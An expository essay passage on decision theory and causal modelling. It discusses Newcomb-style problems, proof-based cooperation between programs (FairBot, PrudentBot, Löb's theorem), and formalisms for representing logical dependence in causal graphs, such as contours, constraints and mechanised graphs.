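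Their blackmail problem adds a second cause of the observation. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter in only two cases: if there are no termites and she would respond by paying $1,000, or if there are termites and she would refuse. In the graph, the letter has arrows coming from the termites and from her policy, and an arrow going to her action. Her policy determines when she gets a letter but has no effect on the termites. If the probability of termites is p, a policy of paying has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of only p × $1,000,000. She should refuse, even though the house never has termites when she gets a letter and pays.

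### When the prediction must match the act

The problem is often stated less carefully. In the version given by Schwarz, a demon fills the box if she has predicted that the participant will take only that box, with no mention of what the participant sees. If we also require that the prediction is always right, the equation for R becomes R = A, and the graph contains

R → B → O → A → R

All four nodes are physical, so the one-way rule permits this cycle. Ordinary causation does not, because the last arrow runs from the act to an earlier prediction. To find out what the equations allow, we can try each possible content of the box and check whether the act matches the prediction:

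| Policy | Box full, so the prediction was "one box" | Box empty, so the prediction was "both" | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one: match | takes one: no match | one |
| Two-boxer | takes both: no match | takes both: match | one |
| Conformist | takes one: match | takes both: match | two |
| Rebel | takes both: no match | takes one: no match | none |

The conformist is in the same position as two people who copy each other, and the rebel is in the same position as a pair in which one person copies and the other does the opposite.

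The predictor will be right about the conformist whether or not it fills the box. Nothing in the problem determines which it will do, although the agent gets $999,000 more if the box is full. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* proposes adding a default, and leans towards leaving the box empty.

The predictor cannot be right about the rebel. A reader of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* concluded from this that the transparent problem was incoherent. Drescher replied that his rule concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so a rebel who finds an empty box and takes it alone does not violate the rule. Yudkowsky blamed the story's claim about the predictor. He wrote that if an agent can see an effect of its decision before deciding, the story needs an account of how the predictor simulates the agent seeing different things and then selects a consistent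 version to show it.

Philosophers have discussed a similar failure in connection with time travel. Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, considers John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If everything works, the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't fire it.

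Ismael argues that such a rocket could exist without contradiction. Firing prevents firing only through a chain of physical causes, and any such chain can break. It follows only that something goes wrong on every attempt: the program has a bug, the probe goes astray or the switch sticks. She also denies that such consistent failure would be a strange coincidence, because the description of a self-defeating launch already implies that it fails. Similarly, the rebel can exist, and so can a very good predictor, but a predictor that has to announce the rebel's actual choice through the contents of the box will get it wrong.

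Making the boxes opaque does not fully solve the problem. An agent that could work out the prediction could still do the opposite. The predictor would then have to simulate an agent that was simulating the predictor, which is a loop between two computations.

### Programs that simulate each other

The one-way rule allows cycles among logical nodes. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and each can read the other's code. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each program runs the other and copies its move. Since each waits for the other's answer, neither ever makes a move.

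If we write the programs' rules as equations, P = Q and Q = P, the equations hold if both programs cooperate or if both defect. But the programs run forever and return neither answer, so a solution to the equations need not be the result of any computation. If the second program's rule is instead to return the opposite of the first program's output, the equations have no solution, and the programs still run forever.

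*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) describes earlier work that looked for combinations of moves consistent with both programs' rules. Many interesting cases had several such combinations or none, so the method did not provide an algorithm for playing the game.

The programs can avoid the regress by comparing code instead of running it. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program get 2 each. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's copy would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. The two copies are therefore a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is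 fragile. Adding a comment to one copy doesn't change how it runs, but it makes the other copy defect.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof can exist because a program's output is a mathematical fact that a statement of arithmetic can express.

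When one FairBot plays another, it might seem that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and write □A for "there is a proof of A". Arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. □A ⇒ B and □B ⇒ A, because those are the programs' rules.
2. If □A and □B are both true, A and B are both true.
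3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore □(A and B) ⇒ (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove □C ⇒ C for some statement C, then it can prove C. Here C is "A and B". Arithmetic can therefore prove that both programs cooperate, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

Löb's theorem is surprising, but a short argument supports it. Suppose arithmetic proves □C ⇒ C but cannot prove C. Then adding "not C" to the axioms gives a consistent system. From "not C" and □C ⇒ C, this system proves that the original axioms do not prove C, which means that the new system is consistent. So it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so arithmetic must prove C.

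The tie between cooperation and defection breaks because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when it doesn't.

As described, FairBot might search forever. A practical version checks only proofs up to some length, so it always stops. If the limit is high enough, a bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that the programs still cooperate. The programs never run each other, so there is no regress.

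The two FairBots can have different code, even in different programming languages, and under certain conditions they can use different axioms. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths. A player who replaces one of the FairBots with a program that defects therefore gets 1 instead of 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof by Löb's theorem to argue that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

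FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to also require a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires this axiom, because the proof must rule out a false proof that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

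### Why there is only one answer

A depends on whether B is provable, and B depends on whether A is provable, so the FairBots form a cycle among logical facts. Their behavior still has only one possible description, by a theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the symbol □.

Suppose that p must be equivalent to some formula F(p), and that p occurs in F only inside a □. The fixed-point theorem says that there is a formula without p that satisfies the equivalence. A companion theorem says that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The restriction to occurrences inside □ makes the difference:

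| Requirement | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ⇔ p | every statement |
| p ⇔ not p | none |
| p ⇔ □p | one: p is true |
| p ⇔ not □p | one: p is equivalent to "arithmetic is consistent" |

The top two rows are the familiar copying and reversing loops. In the bottom two rows, p depends on whether a proof of p exists, and each loop has a unique solution.

To apply this to games, Barasz and colleagues define modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based only on whether certain statements about its opponent are provable. These statements can be about what the opponent does against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents, as in PrudentBot's second test. Each agent has a rank and can refer only to other agents of lower rank, so the chain of references must end. When two modal agents play each other, substituting one agent's rule into the other's gives a single formula of the required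 kind. Each agent's action is therefore determined, and two members of the team wrote a program that computes it.

Even a contrarian opponent does not cause a contradiction. Suppose FairBot plays a program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that FairBot defects. If FairBot copied the contrarian's move and the contrarian reversed FairBot's, no outcome would be consistent. But these programs respond to proofs. If the contrarian cooperates, it has found a proof that FairBot defects. Its search can be checked, so there is also a proof that the contrarian cooperates, and FairBot therefore cooperates. Arithmetic would then have proved the false statement that FairBot defects. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the contrarian must defect, and FairBot defects too because it cannot find a proof that the contrarian cooperates. Arithmetic cannot prove that FairBot defects, so the contrarian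 never finds the proof it would need to cooperate.

These loops also have exactly one answer after an intervention that replaces one agent's rule with "always defect" or "always cooperate", because the theorem still applies to the resulting formulas. When one FairBot is replaced, the remaining FairBot defects against an unconditional defector and cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. However, this intervention swaps one program for another before the game, so the opponent reads different code. In Newcomb's problem, agents instead have to suppose that the original code returns something it does not return.

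The theorem also does not determine which outcome results in games where the players want different kinds of cooperation. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with more than one attractive joint outcome, the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the game into a coordination or bargaining problem without showing how to resolve it.

### An agent in its own graph

Yudkowsky and Soares write an agent's choice as FDT(P, G, x), where P is the agent's probabilities, G its graph and x its observation. One node in G stands for the output of FDT(P, G, x), so the graph contains a node whose name refers to the whole graph. This seems to require the graph to contain a complete representation of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end.

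A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a program can work with an accurate description of itself, using a technique called quining. The idea also works in English:

Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the whole two-line text. In the same way, the agent can refer to its own computation without containing an endless series of copies. It can also have a node for the computation's result without knowing what that result is.

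The agent might also try to predict its decision as a step towards making it, in which case it would be simulating itself and would never finish. The decision formula avoids this because the agent sets the node without having to calculate its value first. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also argues that if the agent knows the starting state of its computation, that knowledge screens off the outside factors that shaped it. Deleting the arrows into the node should then lose nothing the agent needs.

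Deleting those arrows also breaks any cycle that passes through the agent's own node. But if another agent's behavior depends on how this agent would respond to that behavior, the deleted arrows may be part of the decision problem being modeled.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game of this kind. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A person submits a program to play against programs that use timeless decision theory. Those programs have access to its code, but each is equally likely to be playing the submitted program or another timeless decision theory program.

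Suppose the person submits a causal decision theory program, which always defects. A timeless program calculates that if it cooperates, others of its kind will too, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, compared with 1 if it defects. So it cooperates, and the submitted program gets 6. A submitted timeless program would get 5, so even someone who follows timeless decision theory should submit the causal one.

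Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the theory for cases where the other party's behavior depends directly on the agent's decision. In this case, the other party's behavior depends on how the agent's decision would change with the other party's. The timeless programs might also choose to defect whenever someone submits a causal program, to remove the incentive to submit one. Then each side's best choice depends on how the other would respond, and nothing determines who goes first. Yudkowsky called this an open problem.

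### Red or green

The red-or-green problem also seems to contain a loop. An agent is told that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong color. One reader of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* noticed that this message leads to a regress. If the simulation received the same message, and the message was true then too, there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that.

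Another reader suggested a procedure with only one simulation, in which the predictor tells the simulated agent that it got the answer wrong. If the simulated agent then picks the wrong color, the predictor gives the real agent the same message. Otherwise, it says nothing. The real agent never hears anything false, though the simulated one may.

Let K be the correct color, which a coin toss has already decided. The agent's policy has two parts: D_message, its choice if it hears the message, and D_silence, its choice if it hears nothing. The message depends on D_message and K, and determines which part of the policy controls the action. No path leads back to a logical node. The message is a collider, so an agent that has heard it can infer K from its own choice. But setting D_message to the other color only changes when the message arrives and leaves K the same.

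An agent that chooses deterministically always dies if it hears this message. It can still use silence to infer that its answer to the message would have been correct. If it picks that color when it hears nothing, it survives half the time, but if it picks the other color, it never survives.

The predictor could instead define the wrong color as whichever one the simulated agent picks. K then depends on D_message, and a deterministic agent always gets shot, but this is still not a contradiction. One reader compared it to judging the sentence "You will decide that this statement is false", which is either true or false but cannot be judged correctly by the person it addresses. An agent that flipped a fair coin the simulation couldn't predict would have a one-half chance of survival, so another commenter always stipulates that the predictor penalizes anyone who randomizes.

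## Graphs that keep logical links separate from causal arrows

The graphs so far use one kind of arrow for both physical causes and logical dependence, so the modeller has to choose a direction for every logical link and may create a cycle. She could instead draw logical dependence as a separate kind of link, perhaps one with no direction, but she would then have to define what the link means and how interventions affect it.

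In a 2014 forum discussion of Newcomb's problem, a participant asked whether causal graphs could include two-way edges for correlations. Someone who works with such graphs replied that people can draw any edge they like, as long as they define what its absence means. In the gas grill's graph, for example, the missing arrow from meat to flame means that changing the meat never changes the flame.

### Two-headed edges

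Causal modellers already use a two-headed edge. In Pearl's graphs, A ↔ B means that A and B have at least one common cause that the modeller has not drawn. In the dice example, the modeller could leave out the number in the envelope and write S_M ↔ S_N.

The two-headed edge stands for arrows from a hidden cause into both sums. When the prankster sets the Mongolian sum to 12, he removes the hidden arrow into that sum and therefore the two-headed edge, so the average on Neptune stays at 7. The edge also cannot complete a cycle, because no arrows lead into the hidden cause.

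If the modeller joins two copies of an agent with a two-headed edge, she can predict that they will act alike. But an agent that sets its own act expects no change in the other's, as causal decision theory says. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their argument that causal decision theorists take both boxes requires only that the action be causally independent of the prediction. A two-headed edge preserves that independence.

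The forum reply also described a plain line, from the work of the statistician Steffen Lauritzen. It joins two variables that have influenced each other until they settled into equilibrium. Compare A → B ↔ C ← D with A → B — C ← D:

| Does A carry information about C? | Hidden common cause (B ↔ C) | Settled feedback (B — C) |
|---|---|---|
| When nothing else is known | no | yes |
| When B and D are known | yes | no |

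Changing A by hand can change C if B and C influence each other, but not if they only share a hidden cause, even though the two graphs look almost the same. Neither edge fits two agents who have never met but run the same computation. The agents exchange no feedback, and a hidden cause would not make one agent's act change when the other sets its own.

### A deterministic link between copies

The 2014 discussion concerned a proposal to add another kind of link, called entanglement, to causal decision theory. In one version, two agents facing two decisions are entangled if, given the same beliefs, they would act alike in each decision. An agent considering an act assumes the other agent would act the same way, then follows the causal arrows forward from both acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two entangled copies would compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so they would cooperate.

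The participant who asked about two-way edges suggested that the linked values need not be equal and could be related by any invertible function. A link could then join two agents that always make opposite choices. Such links can contradict one another even though they have no direction. For example, with only two options, three agents cannot each do the opposite of the other two.

A reader asked where the logical nodes come from, since the proposal starts with a graph in which somebody has already identified the relevant agents. Another reader thought that agents might learn the links from experience. If several copies of a learning program each controlled a robot arm, and all the arms moved in unison, each copy would learn that it controls every arm. It would need extra information to conclude that the arms are independent.

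However, a program would learn the same thing if the other arms had sensors and imitated its arm. If somebody jammed that arm, arms that imitate it would stop, while arms controlled by the same program would keep moving. Anyone who draws a link between copies therefore has to specify whether it joins their physical movements or the outputs of their programs.

### Links that no intervention cuts

In his philosophy doctoral thesis, *Concrete Causation*, Poellinger (2012) develops a full set of rules for undirected links in causal graphs. He calls these links epistemic contours and the enlarged graph a causal knowledge pattern. A contour joins two variables by one-to-one functions in both directions, so the value of either variable determines the value of the other. It could join a temperature in Celsius to its Fahrenheit equivalent, or "lightning" in everyday speech to "atmospheric electrostatic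 discharge" in a scientific model. Modellers usually avoid including both variables in such a pair.

An intervention never removes a contour. Suppose a heater has arrows to both the Celsius and Fahrenheit values, and someone sets the Celsius value to 40 by hand. The contour makes the Fahrenheit value 104, but a remaining arrow from the heater might give it a different value. Poellinger therefore deletes the arrows into the variable being set and into every variable joined to it by contours. For the same reason, he does not allow two simultaneous interventions that would give linked variables incompatible values.

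Poellinger's definition also requires that if contours join X to Y and Y to Z, another contour joins X to Z. This works only if going from X to Z directly gives the same value as going through Y. He seems to take this for granted, but the case of the three contrary agents shows that the definition must require it.

Contradictions can arise even if nobody intervenes. In one of Poellinger's examples, two variables must be equal, but one is the minimum of two inputs and the other is the maximum of two different inputs. If one input to the maximum is 1 and the other three inputs are 0, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. Poellinger's solution requires knowing which values are normal. If 0 is normal for every input, the unusual 1 explains what happened, and the modeller deletes the arrows that would have made the linked variables 0. If unusual inputs on both sides require different values,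 he accepts that the pattern is useless for causal inference.

To test for cycles, the modeller merges all the variables that contours join and checks whether the remaining arrows form a cycle. The graph X → Y → Z with a contour between X and Z fails, because setting Z changes X, which changes Y, even though Y is supposed to be a cause of Z. After merging the variables in an ordinary causal loop, the modeller can no longer set one without the others, but variables joined by contours could not be set separately anyway.

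### A contour in Newcomb's problem

Poellinger's graph for Newcomb's problem has a contour between the act and the prediction:

deliberation → act — prediction → contents → payout

There is also an arrow from the act to the payout. Merging the act and the prediction leaves no cycle, so the graph passes Poellinger's test. Setting the act to "one box" deletes the arrow from deliberation but keeps the contour, so the prediction is also "one box" and the payout is $1,000,000. Setting the act to "both boxes" gives $1,000, so he recommends taking one box.

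The contour carries information backwards in time, although no arrow points that way. Poellinger holds that the act determines the prediction without causing it. He also accepts that, in the graph, the act causes the predictor to prepare the boxes as it does. Because he intends his graphs to describe how someone organizes knowledge, he isn't making what would be a strange claim about physics.

He treats the prisoner's dilemma in the same way when each prisoner is certain that they both think alike. He distinguishes these cases from medical versions of Newcomb's problem, where research may find a real common cause whose influence a free choice would cut off. His approach therefore seems to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and to permit smoking in the lesion problem.

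Contours have to be one-to-one, so they cannot represent a predictor that is right 99% of the time unless the modeller moves the errors to the arrow between the prediction and the contents. A contour also cannot join 678 × 987 to its last digit, because the digit does not determine the product.

A more serious problem is that contours remain in place under every intervention. Suppose somebody grabs the chooser's hand and forces her to take both boxes. The graph then implies that the predictor foresaw this, which may be right if the predictor foresees everything. But it would also imply that a copy of the chooser in another room takes both boxes, even though nobody has forced the copy. In the graph with a logical node, the modeller can set either the node D for the chooser's computation or the physical act A, and only setting D affects the copy. A contour between physical acts does not allow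 this distinction.

### Intentions that a predictor can respond to

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reaches the same recommendation without adding a new kind of link. He defended taking both boxes for many years, then changed his mind in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*. In Poellinger's account, Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision situation, which includes the agent's beliefs, knowledge and principles of choice. Ordinary causal arrows run from this node to both the act and the prediction, so the graph has no cycle and no arrow points backwards in time.

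Spohn keeps the arrow into the act, which a causal decision theorist would delete. His reason is that a rational agent acts on its own deliberation, and an act without that cause would not express the agent's reasons. To decide, the agent removes the added node and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow is for choosing and does not imply that the act caused the prediction. On the resulting graph, taking one box is better.

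Poellinger objects that Spohn has added a fixed disposition to the story, which makes deciding look like discovering what one was already inclined to do. He also doubts that the arrow from the act to the prediction has a clear meaning. If it is causal, it runs backwards in time, and if it stands for a common cause, an intervention on the act should cut it.

A participant in the 2014 discussion thought Spohn's nodes for intentions were very similar to Yudkowsky's logical nodes. They are similar when a predictor examines the agent, because the prediction and the act have a common parent in both graphs. They differ when two agents who have never met run the same computation. Each agent has its own physical intention, and changing one does not change the other, whereas a single logical node is a parent of both acts.

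### Why the parts have to add up to the total

Logical links also cause trouble in ordinary medicine. Doctors measure low-density cholesterol (LDL), high-density cholesterol (HDL) and total cholesterol. Leaving aside a third kind of cholesterol, LDL + HDL = total. An ordinary causal model requires that the variables can be set to any combination of values, but nobody could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190.

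*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds the sum, total = LDL + HDL, as a constraint, which is a set of allowed combinations of values that holds under every intervention. If the sum were a structural equation instead, an intervention on the total would replace the equation and leave the patient with a total that differs from the sum of its parts.

This makes it harder to change the total. Suppose that a patient's diet gives her an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70, and someone sets the total to 180. The equations for LDL and HDL still give 120 and 70, so no allowed combination satisfies them. Beckers and colleagues therefore define an operation called disconnecting, written disc(X), which deletes the equation for X without choosing a new value. The constraint and the remaining equations then determine what X can be:

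| Setting the total to 180 | LDL | HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect neither | no solution | no solution |
| Disconnect LDL | 110 | 70 |
| Disconnect HDL | 120 | 60 |
| Disconnect both | any two values that add up to 180 | |

LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries and HDL helps to clear it, so the same fall in total cholesterol is good for the patient in the second row and bad for her in the third. The question "What if her total cholesterol were 180?" has no single answer unless we specify how the total would fall.

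Beckers and colleagues make a similar point with a dot on a sheet of paper. Coordinates X and Y describe the dot's position, and so do its distance and angle from the corner. Someone who changes X could slide the dot sideways, move it along a line from the corner, or rotate it around the corner. What she disconnects determines which movement she means.

The same choice arises with arithmetic. In one long multiplication, we add 4746, 54240 and 610200 to get 669186. If we set the sum to 669168 and disconnect the smallest part, that part becomes 4728. We could instead disconnect either of the other parts and reduce it by 18. The method records what the modeller decided to change, but it does not determine which part she should choose.

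If an intervention has no solution, any statement about its result counts as true. This is vacuism again, but only for interventions that conflict with the constraints.

Beckers and colleagues allow cycles among the equations, which may therefore have no solution, one solution or several. With constraints, the same is true even if the arrows form no cycle.

### Constraints that an intervention switches off

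*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives each constraint a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, the constraint that supply equals demand in a market still holds if someone intervenes on supply or demand, but not if someone fixes the price.

An ordinary structural equation for X is a constraint that holds unless someone sets X. Other constraints are not tied to a single variable. In a chemical reaction that Blom and colleagues study, an enzyme is either free or bound to another molecule. The free and bound amounts add up to the starting total unless someone holds either amount fixed. Blom and colleagues prove that no ordinary structural model with the reaction's four variables can describe both how its equilibrium depends on the starting amounts and how it responds to every intervention.

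At the other extreme, some laws hold under every intervention. For a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume, the ideal gas law relates pressure and temperature. An ordinary model would need one equation giving pressure from temperature and another giving temperature from pressure, which together form a cycle. It would also allow someone to set both variables to values that violate the law. A model with a constraint represents the law once, without a direction, and has no solution when the two settings violate it.

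In the cholesterol example, a modeller who uses this method could specify that the equation for LDL stops applying when someone sets the total. Setting the total to 180 would then always change LDL to 110. With the method of Beckers and colleagues, she can instead choose what to disconnect each time she sets the total. They acknowledge that the models of Blom and colleagues allow a more general class of constraints, but point out that those models have no equivalent of disconnecting.

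The list of interventions is useful for two calculators. The modeller can require the screens to agree unless somebody tampers with one of them, which avoids the mistake of a permanent contour between two physical acts. But to write the list, she must already know which interventions would break the connection.

Blom and colleagues note that their models lack the intuitive graphs of ordinary causal models. One way to draw constraints is with bipartite graphs, which have two kinds of node and only join nodes of different kinds. If one kind stands for variables and the other for equations, the gas law can have its own node, joined to pressure and temperature, with no arrow between those two variables. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026), which cites Blom and colleagues, uses graphs of this type. An equation node represents a relation that variables must satisfy,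 whereas a logical node such as O_P holds the unknown value of one computation.

### Nodes for mechanisms

Another way to separate the two kinds of dependence is to draw the graph in two layers. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second node for the mechanism that produces it. For an action, the mechanism is the agent's policy. Arrows between mechanisms show how one mechanism depends on another, while arrows between ordinary variables show what causes what once the mechanisms are fixed.

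In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's policy has an arrow to her action and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor takes account of how she decides. This graph allows three calculations:

- Setting the action leaves the prediction alone, so the chooser takes both boxes, as in causal decision theory.
- Observing the action is evidence about the policy, and therefore about the prediction. This is the evidential calculation.
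- Setting the policy changes both the action and the prediction, so the chooser takes one box, as in functional decision theory.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that such models can distinguish these three theories and generate a taxonomy of decision theories.

Cycles can arise in the layer of mechanisms. If each of two players adopts a policy in response to the other's, the arrows between their policies run both ways. There may then be several pairs of policies in which each is a response to the other, or no such pair. The players' actions can still follow one another in time without a cycle.

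The second layer does not explain why two distant copies should change together, since they have separate bodies and policies and no signal passes between them. A modeller could merge the two policy nodes or give them a common parent, but her reason would be that they carry out the same computation, which is the reason Yudkowsky gives for a logical node.

### Two independent routes to one answer

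Ordinary causal models give each variable one structural equation, but people often have more than one way to work out the same result. In *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, Richardson, Peters and Halpern (2024) allow several mechanisms for one variable by using a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several variables and end at several others. Each arrow represents a separate mechanism with its own hidden input, and the hidden inputs are mutually independent. A probability distribution fits the hypergraph if we can add such inputs so that each arrow's source variables and hidden input determine its target variables.

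If X has its own mechanism, drawing two arrows from X to Y forces Y to be an exact function of X. Each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that determines Y from X and a hidden input, and the two hidden inputs are independent. Once X is known, the two mechanisms can always give the same value of Y only if that value doesn't vary with either hidden input.

This represents functional dependence without adding a new kind of edge, and it suits calculators that use different methods. If X is the keys pressed and Y is the result, one arrow can stand for long multiplication and the other for the method that subtracts 8,814 from 678,000. For both methods to give the same result, that result must depend only on the keys.

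But when a computation is fully specified, its keys are fixed, so neither arrow into the product starts from a variable. The argument then makes the product a constant, and the inspector can't give 669186 a probability of one half. To keep that probability, she has to record only one route, or let the two routes share a hidden input that represents her ignorance, in which case they are no longer independent mechanisms.

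Hypergraphs may contain cycles, but a cycle can rule out very little. If X and Y have arrows only to each other, every joint distribution fits the graph, because the hidden input for X can determine X by itself, and the mechanism for Y can then combine X with an independent input to produce the right probabilities. Intervening on a variable with two mechanisms is also more complicated, because overriding only one leaves the other holding the variable to its old value, so both have to be overridden.

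### The calculators in two formalisms

The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune show what a separate link adds. Consider how Poellinger's contours and the constraints of Beckers and colleagues handle them. Let R_M and R_N be the results that the two calculators compute, before either result reaches a screen. Let u be the product, which the inspector does not know. If both calculators work, the equations are

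R_M = u

R_N = u

O_M = R_M

O_N = R_N

One version of the graph joins R_M and R_N with a contour, and the other adds a constraint that they be equal. The link should not join the screens. If a contour joined them, changing the Mongolian display would also change the one on Neptune, and a dead battery in one place would blank the screen in the other.

Now suppose that the product is in fact 669186:

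| What happens | Contour between the results | Constraint on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | both screens show 669186 | both screens show 669186 |
| Someone makes the Mongolian screen show 669168 | Neptune shows 669186 | Neptune shows 669186 |
| Someone sets R_M to 669168 | both screens show 669168 | no solution |
| Someone sets R_M to 669168 and disconnects R_N | same as the row above | both screens show 669168 |

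The formalisms differ only in what happens when someone sets R_M without mentioning R_N. Poellinger's rule deletes the arrows into both results, which has the same effect as disconnecting R_N automatically. Beckers and colleagues leave that step to the modeller, so she can see that supposing a different result in Mongolia means giving up the equation for the result on Neptune.

If nobody intervenes, the link makes no difference. Both results equal u, so the screens agree without it, and the inspector prices every bet correctly. But without the link, setting R_M to 669168 would leave R_N at 669186. The contour and the constraint therefore add only a claim about what would happen if one of the results were different. Causal decision theorists and their opponents dispute this claim, and observing the screens cannot settle it.

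Merging R_M and R_N gives Yudkowsky's O_P, a single node with an arrow to each screen. Keeping them separate avoids an arrow from a mathematical fact to a machine, but the modeller still has to decide how much mathematics to include. If the constraint also required each result to be the true product of 678 and 987, only 669186 would be allowed. The model would then have no solution with R_M set to 669168, whatever she disconnected.
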